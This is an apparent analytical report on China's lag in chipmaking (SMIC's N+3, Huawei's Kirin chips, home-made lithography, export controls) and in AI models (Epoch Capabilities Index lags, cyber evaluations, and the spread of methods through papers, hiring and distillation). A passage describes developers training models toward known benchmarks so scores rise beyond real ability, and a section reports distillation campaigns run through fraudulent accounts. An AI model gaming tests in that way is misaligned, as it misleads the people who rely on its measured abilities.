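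Engineers raise the yield by adjusting the process recipe, which sets the temperature, gas flow, timing and other conditions at every step. Much of the recipe is written down, but even the company that owns it may not know which details matter. Intel therefore reproduces its development factory in each new factory, down to small details of the equipment, under a policy it calls "Copy Exactly". A rival that has only the finished chip cannot do this.

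Making more chips helps a manufacturer improve because it can learn from each wafer what went wrong. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that memory-chip makers' costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of output, much as costs had in aircraft factories. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one. But experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, so each new generation gives followers a chance to catch up.

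Customers pay for that next generation. TSMC invested more than $120 billion in factories and equipment between 2021 and 2024, mainly from selling chips to firms such as Apple and Nvidia. That was more than the Big Fund had raised in a decade. ASML's customers also paid to finish EUV. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and gave it about €1.4 billion for research.

China's state money is less overwhelming than it looks, and officials have had to choose where to spend it without customers to guide them. A nearly $20 billion project to build a chip factory in Wuhan collapsed around 2021 without producing a commercial chip.

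### SMIC and Huawei in late 2026

The best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is called N+3. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart an N+3 chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, which Huawei had put in its best phones in late 2025. They measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process from 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 is still well short of Samsung's 5-nanometre process and of TSMC's, which also dates from 2020.

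A single measurement can make SMIC look better than it is. The closest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 in Intel's newest processor, but STEEL Team and colleagues call this comparison cherry-picked because a chip's performance depends on all its layers. They found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performed about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier, but its efficiency was worse. Apple's low-power core did 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt rather than 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. Some of this gap comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

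Huawei released a successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. It stacks two pieces of silicon. According to Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, Huawei says this gives 55 per cent more transistors in the same area without a finer manufacturing process. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein put the new chip about three years behind Apple's, down from four for the previous one. The analysts also warned about yield and heat. Each piece is about 1.2 square centimetres. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 55 per cent of the pieces would work, but joining them untested would leave only 30 per cent of the stacks working.

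The leaders can use stacking too. STEEL Team and colleagues applied Huawei's way of counting to an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

### Home-made lithography machines

In July 2026, news organisations citing unnamed sources reported that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines. The leading maker is reportedly Shanghai Aishengna (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). The reported plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (James, 2026, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*). ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

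A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to produce such machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines a year is hardly commercial scale, so that forecast could still prove right, though the news recalls General Groves, whose forecast for the Soviet bomb was far too long. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports that a UBS analyst judged in September that Chinese lithography was about where ASML had been in 2004, a backward-looking lag of 22 years. The forward-looking lag may be much shorter, because Chinese engineers know which design worked and can study the ASML machines in their own factories.

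Delivering a machine also does not guarantee that it will be used to make chips. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China had announced another DUV machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of it being used in mass production. The machines also need suitable chemicals, including immersion resist, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the immersion resist market, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

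China is much further from a working EUV machine. By August 2026 it had a prototype, but the prototype had produced no chips. In October a two-year-old company, Langdao Silex, showed a light source with an output of just over 15 watts and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) notes that ASML was using 250-watt sources by 2018. With the same mirrors and resist, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose a wafer. Langdao Silex's source can also run for only 100 hours without stopping, whereas chip factories work around the clock.

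Langdao Silex's 15-watt EUV light source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). That estimate covers only the light source. A complete machine also needs mirrors, a vacuum system and a stage that positions the wafer to within a few nanometres, and the experts Jo interviewed doubted that China would have a commercially viable machine within ten years. They also thought that state-backed projects were under pressure to announce results. However, ASML's early sources produced only about 10 watts around 2011, and its engineers reached 250 watts about six years later, so starting at 15 watts does not rule out success.

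### Export controls or difficulty?

The United States restricted sales of American technology to Huawei in 2019 and extended its controls to China's whole advanced chip industry in 2022. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. These controls hurt Huawei. In 2020 it was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but it then lost access to TSMC and had to use SMIC's 7-nanometre process for its next advanced phone chip, released in 2023.

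But SMIC was already behind before the main controls took effect.

| Level of technology | TSMC | SMIC | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16- or 14-nanometre process | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7-nanometre process | 2018 | 2021 or 2022 | 3 to 4 |
| Density of TSMC's N6 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
| Density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process | 2020 | Not yet | More than 6 |

When SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019, it could still buy almost any tool except EUV, and it was already four years behind. The lag has grown since then, at the point where TSMC started to use EUV. This suggests that the controls have delayed SMIC by a few years at most so far. We can't be sure, because later generations are harder for everyone and SMIC might have fallen further behind even without the controls.

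The controls seem to have affected cost more than density. To reach about the same density as TSMC's N6, SMIC has to split its finest wiring pattern into four, while TSMC splits its own into two at most. STEEL Team and colleagues also found only one library of basic circuit designs in the Kirin chip, while N6 offers customers two. They attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's limited access to design software.

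The technology has been hard to master even for firms that faced no such controls. Intel tried to make its 10-nanometre process without EUV, using some of the methods that SMIC uses now. It had planned to start around 2016 but didn't reach high volume until 2019. GlobalFoundries, an American company with rich Arab owners, gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because of the cost. Nikon of Japan, which had made excellent lithography machines for decades, built an EUV prototype but abandoned the effort. Nikon isn't a perfect test, though, because the American government had kept it out of the consortium that did much of the early EUV research, while letting ASML in.

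EUV machines are hard to build, and export controls stop China from buying them. TSMC and Samsung can't build one either, but they can buy one from ASML, which buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. China is therefore trying to make the machines alone, which no other country has done, and a $100 billion fund has to cover many industries at once.

Export controls can also speed up a rival's work on its own tools. When Chinese factories could buy from ASML without limits, they had little reason to risk their yield on an untested Chinese machine. Now they have a strong reason, though they still buy from ASML. China accounted for about 16 per cent of the company's sales in the first half of 2026, and that money helps pay for ASML's next machines.

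### Why etching was easier

China has done much better in chipmaking tools other than lithography. The Chinese firms AMEC and Naura and the Chinese-American firm ACM Research mass-produce etching, deposition and cleaning tools that Chinese chipmakers use and that Tom's Hardware describes as world-class. These tools must also be extremely precise, so precision alone does not explain why lithography has lagged.

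One difference is that a new supplier can start more easily in etching than in lithography. A factory has many etching machines doing jobs of varying difficulty, so it can try a new supplier's machine on one easy step, compare the wafers with those from a foreign machine, and send the supplier the results. If the machine does badly, the factory loses only a few wafers. AMEC learned this way from demanding customers, including TSMC, before the controls tightened. Trying a new lithography machine is riskier because it prints the patterns for many layers, each of which must line up with the one below.

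Skills were also easier to get in etching and deposition. Several American and Japanese companies make these tools, and many Chinese engineers had worked for them. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, spent about twenty years in Silicon Valley, at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials. Far fewer people have worked on EUV machines, most of them for ASML or its suppliers.

The ban on EUV has probably also helped Chinese toolmakers. Multi-patterning replaces one difficult exposure with extra rounds of deposition and etching, so SMIC needs more of the tools that Chinese firms can make, and those firms get more practice making them.

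### Three countries that caught up

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan started far behind in chips and caught up, so a country with a determined government can overcome a rival's lead in this industry. In 1976 Japan's government and five electronics companies began a four-year joint research project, and the state paid about 40 per cent of the cost. By 1986 Japanese companies were selling more chips than American companies.

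Samsung entered the market for advanced memory chips in 1983. It licensed a design from the American firm Micron and hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. Its first product was about four years behind the leaders, but by 1992 Samsung had become the first company to develop a 64-megabit memory chip. The South Korean government gave it cheap credit, and it kept investing during slumps, when its competitors cut back.

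Taiwan's government paid for engineers to train at the American company RCA in 1976. In 1987 it put up nearly half the money for TSMC, and the Dutch company Philips contributed both money and technology. TSMC made only chips that other firms had designed, so it could combine the orders of hundreds of customers and learn from all of them. TSMC took about thirty years to overtake Intel.

State help was therefore useful, perhaps essential, in each case. But it paid for entry into an open market, where newcomers could license designs, buy the best foreign tools and sell to customers worldwide. China had much of this access until about 2019 and made considerable progress, but did not catch up. It also started its most serious effort later, when a leading-edge factory cost around $20 billion, up from the few hundred million dollars typical in the 1980s.

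Hiring skilled people could still narrow the gap quickly. Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at TSMC, joined Samsung in 2011, and Samsung began making 14-nanometre chips slightly before TSMC had its equivalent. He moved to SMIC in 2017, two years before it also reached 14 nanometres. One engineer cannot have been the only cause, but the timing fits the evidence from bomb programmes that tacit knowledge spreads when the people who have it move.

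### How leads have ended

Intel had the best manufacturing process in the world in 2014 but had lost that position by 2018, despite having money and access to tools. TSMC did not need to steal Intel's secrets to overtake it. Intel's 10-nanometre process combined too many difficult changes at once, and while its engineers struggled with it, TSMC moved ahead in smaller steps. Intel had also turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone, and phone chips later gave TSMC huge volume and customers who wanted a better process every year. Intel had helped to pay for EUV but began using it several years after TSMC.

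The lead in lithography has passed from one company to another twice. The American company GCA sold the first successful machine of the modern type in 1978, and within a decade Nikon had overtaken it with more reliable machines. ASML overtook Nikon in the 2000s, helped by its early success with immersion, and extended its lead when it became the only company to commercialise EUV. Both times, the company that took the lead could buy parts from the best suppliers and sell to the same chipmakers as the company it overtook.

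A leader in this industry seems to keep its lead as long as it earns enough money and experience from each generation of technology to develop the next, and handles every difficult change roughly right. The lead is most at risk when the technology changes or a competitor wins a new market. Export controls keep Chinese firms from buying the technology they would need for the next change, but they do not protect TSMC or ASML from their own mistakes.

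A slowdown at the frontier would also help China. Memory cells built into processors show signs of one, having hardly shrunk in TSMC's latest processes. SMIC can still improve, though at rising cost. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that it could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process without EUV. They also note that SMIC is licensing its best processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, on the government's orders. They do not think China is closing the gap, but argue that Chinese chips can matter strategically once they are good enough for phones, networks and running AI models.

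## How far behind the leaders are rival AI developers?

China's best chip factories are more than six years behind TSMC on one measure, but its AI developers are only months behind their American rivals. The estimate in months can double if researchers use a different test or a different rule for calling two models equal.

Researchers usually compare either Chinese models with American ones or open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. The two comparisons overlap a good deal because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed.

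### Reading a lag off an index

Testers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many. As scaling01 explains, it assumes that each model has one level of capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

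1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise above that point. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that haven't been run on the same benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

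Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026. It has 157.3 points in the index scores that Epoch AI used that September. This falls between the scores of two American models that each led the index when they came out. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, has 156.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, has 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. If the frontier rose steadily between the two American releases, it passed Kimi K3's level in mid-February, which gives a lag of 4.9 months.

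To compare China with the United States, Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and counts the time since the best American model was last at most one point ahead of it. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the day it came out. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, so the average lag over time is longer than the lag on a release day.

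### Three, four or seven months

| Data up to | Who is behind | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models | ECI, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| December 2025 | Chinese models | ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture-assembly test | About 7 months |
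| October 2026 | Open-weight models | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese models were further behind than open-weight models (seven months versus three), partly because the American company Meta also releases open-weight models. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, as level with the best closed model until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. China had no model that matched GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4 came out. The two estimates also use different rules for ties.

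The rise from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models were falling further behind. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3.

In its May figures, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were eight points, or four months, behind the frontier. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points should take nearly seven months. Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so a slightly worse model can still count as level. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher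 score, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month could be due to rounding and to progress coming in steps.

Under the rule for ties, Kimi K3 would probably also count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which would cut its lag to less than three months. The six-month figure for early 2026 is a better guide than the four-month figure to when open-weight models clearly reached an earlier leader's level.

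### The releases of autumn 2026

Chinese models gained a lot of ground on American ones in the summer of 2026. In Epoch AI's September scores, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 11 points in late April and by five points after Kimi K3 came out. The best American score rose by less than a point in between.

American companies then released a series of stronger models. By 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 12 points little more than a month earlier, and it grew because the best American score rose by seven points while the best Chinese score rose by one.

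Huxiu also notes that the gap was only four points in January. That comparison is less reliable because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index to give more weight to unpublished questions.

A new release by the leader can widen the gap in points without immediately lengthening the backward-looking lag, which is measured from when the leader passed the follower's current level. Kimi K3 scored below a model from 5 March, so by early December Chinese and open-weight models were at most about nine months behind on the ECI. The lag is shorter if a newer model, such as MiniMax-M4, has matched a later American one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit. The autumn releases will lengthen the lag later if Chinese developers are slow to reach the new level.

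The cyber estimate is more recent. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases it on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The estimated lag also grows until a better open-weight model appears.

### Different tests, different lags

In July, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, less than a third of its lag on the ECI. At the time, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of that index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at programming. Moonshot's own announcement gave results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an American model released a week earlier, on 19 of them. But none of the 35 tested cyber skills or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

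The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. One 2026 analysis used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it compared when closed and open-weight models first reached each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

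This is probably because developers train their models towards tests they know. Public test questions can get into the training data, so the model has already seen the answers. Developers can also build many practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. The model's score then rises more than its ability to do other work. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do more of it.

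The estimate from private tests may somewhat overstate the gap, though. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions, which could have raised their models' scores.

The gap may also be wider on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on two kinds of hacking task. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence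 because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Researchers even disagree about whether the lag has been shrinking or growing. AISI found that the cyber lag had fallen from between six and ten months for models released in most of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks instead found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. These results are too mixed to justify extending any of the trends into the future.

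### Does the gap move in cycles?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap repeatedly opens and closes, which would make these disagreements less surprising. In their account, a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history into three eras. In the first, developers mainly made models larger. The second began in September 2024 with o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The third began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which was reliable enough to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools.

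By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the third era, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each new era.

The ECI supports the idea of cycles better than it supports the claim that catch-up time halved. Open-weight models had drawn level just before the first reasoning models appeared, and then fell behind again. The frontier's rate of improvement also increased from six points a year to 14. But catch-up time hardly changed. On Epoch AI's scores, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after only 4.3 months, and open-weight models took four to five months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues chose different benchmarks for each era, so the halving they found may partly reflect that choice.

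By the time a rival matches the first model of an era, the leader has usually released better ones. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks. If the gap moves in cycles, an estimate made late in a cycle will make followers look closer than they will be a few months later. The summer of 2026 may have been late in a cycle, though it's too early to say whether the American models of that autumn depend on a new method.

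### What the estimates leave out

These lags are measured between releases, but a company can have a model long before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April.

Such delays distort the measured lag only if they differ between leader and follower. If an American company holds a model back for four months and a Chinese company for one, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the real lag. He also suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in the summer of 2026, which would mean Kimi K3 was further behind than it looked.

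Benchmark scores also leave out cost, which can favour either side. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, the tasks that both models solved every time cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. By December the cost advantage had reversed in at least one comparison. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

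Reliability matters more as tasks get longer, because small differences at each step multiply, as they do when a rival copies a complex weapon. Two models can therefore score almost the same on a benchmark of short tasks even though one is much more likely to finish a long task. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks but was not better to use. They also preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 had the higher score.

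A score also doesn't measure how many people a developer can serve. If two countries had equally good models but one had enough chips to run ten times as many copies, that country would be more powerful. But an open-weight developer doesn't have to supply all the chips itself, because other companies can run its model. In August 2026 one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, about twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

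## How do methods and skills pass from one AI developer to another?

A rival that stays within months of the leader has little time to rediscover everything the leader learned. It learns some of this from published papers and code, and some by studying the leader's products. It can also hire people who have worked for the leader, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

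### Papers and code

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and released ChatGPT in 2022, before Google had a comparable product. OpenAI had also published a good deal. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, network dimensions and mix of training data.

The detailed GPT-3 paper did not make the model quick to copy. Meta set out to match GPT-3 and released its version, OPT-175B, in May 2022, two years after the paper. Much of the delay was because Meta started late, beginning the final training run only in late 2021.

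The leading companies then became more secretive. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the engineer Shawn Wang says outsiders know less and less about what the big companies do. He notes that Anthropic published plenty of research on interpreting models but nothing on how it built Claude.

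Chinese and academic developers, by contrast, have become more open about their methods. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 explained the training method and described two approaches that had failed. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models along with the training data and code. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data.

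Such reports help other followers, but the leaders read them too, and a method that improves everyone's training efficiency equally barely changes the gap between them. Most Chinese developers also don't release their training data, even when they publish the weights and the method.

### Working backward from a product

AlphaFold 2, made by DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. When it won an international prediction contest in late 2020, DeepMind had explained only in outline how it worked. A small academic team knew the general design but not the exact network, the measure of error DeepMind had trained it to reduce, or the training techniques. Within seven months the team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold.

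Epoch AI compares RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 on a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect prediction. RoseTTAFold, the academics' model, scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90, so RoseTTAFold came close but still fell short of perfect by about twice as much. DeepMind published its full method and code in July 2021, and by 2022 another academic-led group had trained OpenFold from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The outline of DeepMind's method was therefore enough for academics to reproduce most of the performance, and the full paper helped others reach the rest. Conditions for copying were unusually good, because the protein structures needed for training were in a public database and RoseTTAFold needed only 64 chips for four weeks.

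Reasoning models are a closer test of competition between companies. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI also showed that results improved with more of this training and when the model spent longer reasoning before answering. But the company did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

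DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of their own reasoning models that November, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released the full version of R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February. Release dates may overstate how long the work took. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

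These developers knew from o1 what to aim for and that it was possible, but they still had to find a way to do it. Many researchers guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and could not make either work well at scale. It succeeded with a simpler method that mainly rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1 seven months before o1 came out, so it was better prepared than the short lag suggests.

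### What is hard to learn from a paper

Developers also need judgment about which data to use, which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. The best public evidence of this comes from the few teams that have described their difficulties.

Meta published the logbook of its OPT-175B training run. Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When the model's error shot up, they had to go back to an earlier saved copy and adjust the settings.

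Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a model it described in 2022. The error jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the engineers restarted training from about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. To test whether bad data was the cause, they trained an earlier copy of the model on the same batches, and the error did not jump. The engineers had a remedy but did not know why it worked, which is the same causal ambiguity that Szulanski found in transfers between factories and offices.

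Other problems are easy to explain once someone has found them. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, restarted training its small model SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens. Parts of the network on different chips had started with the same random numbers instead of different ones. The engineers suspected a problem because the model was doing worse than a smaller one they had trained earlier. A newcomer with no earlier model might have missed it, much as Iranian engineers at first missed the effect of sweat on their centrifuges.

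Companies have since automated some of the work of keeping a training run going. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, the run stopped 466 times over one 54-day period, and software handled all but three of those stops without significant help from engineers. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model while training V3, released that December. Knowing how to keep a run going therefore seems less of an obstacle than it was in 2021.

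Choosing what to train may be harder to automate or write down. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If they could learn everything from papers and rival products, they could skip many of those experiments, though some are presumably attempts to find something new.

Meta's experience in 2025 suggests that money and chips are not enough to keep up with rivals. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users that April, and Meta held back the largest one. Meta then offered some researchers at rival companies pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, so it evidently thought it was short of skilled people. But poor management could also explain why it fell behind.

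American newcomers to open-weight models provide stronger evidence, because they can download the best Chinese models and read the reports. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models himself, says in the 2026 podcast *Open models recap* that these companies are nonetheless finding it hard to match the Chinese models. He attributes this to the institutional expertise it takes to train a model that people want to use.

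### People who change employers

Wang attributed the spread of secrets among American developers to "just San Francisco parties". Researchers at different companies have studied or worked together, and they talk to each other. California also doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so people who leave can use what they have learned, though they may not take documents.

An idea can spread in conversation, but using it takes a team. In Schneider and Hauser's interview, Wang's co-host Alessio Fanelli points out that a developer needs experts in algorithms, large computer systems and hardware. A researcher who leaves with a good idea may lack the colleagues to make it work.

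The French company Mistral had such a team from the start. Its founders came from Meta and DeepMind, and two of them had helped write the paper on Meta's first Llama model. In September 2023, five months after founding the company, they released a model that beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3. But Anthropic didn't match GPT-4 until March 2024, a year after that model's release, perhaps because it had less money and computing power than OpenAI.

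Fewer people seem to have carried skills from American companies to Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. It also notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Exceptions include Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025.

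DeepSeek shows that a developer can succeed without many such recruits. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced about 200 of its researchers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Those researchers apparently learned much of the necessary skill from papers, open code and practice.

### What distillation passes on

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains a weaker one (the student) to imitate the answers. The developer can do this without having the teacher's weights or knowing how it was trained. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

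DeepSeek did this openly with R1. It trained several smaller models made by Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated with R1. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), MATH (generally easier problems), and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
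| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights in total, many more than the 32B model, which uses all of its weights for every token.

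The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost almost two-thirds of its score on AIME. It did only a little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four possible answers. A test of easy or familiar problems can therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is.

For a small model, distillation can still work better than independent training. When DeepSeek trained the 32B model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, the model scored 47 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled version.

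A teacher model's reasoning is particularly useful for training a student model. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and security tasks and found that those given a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those given summaries of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's ability also depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can collect and how much compute the developer has for training.

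### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use in China. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mostly concerned reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

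The three cases differ in seriousness. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion from Claude, which might improve a particular skill but could hardly account for a whole model.

In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the companies accused and called distillation the core of all six companies' strategy.

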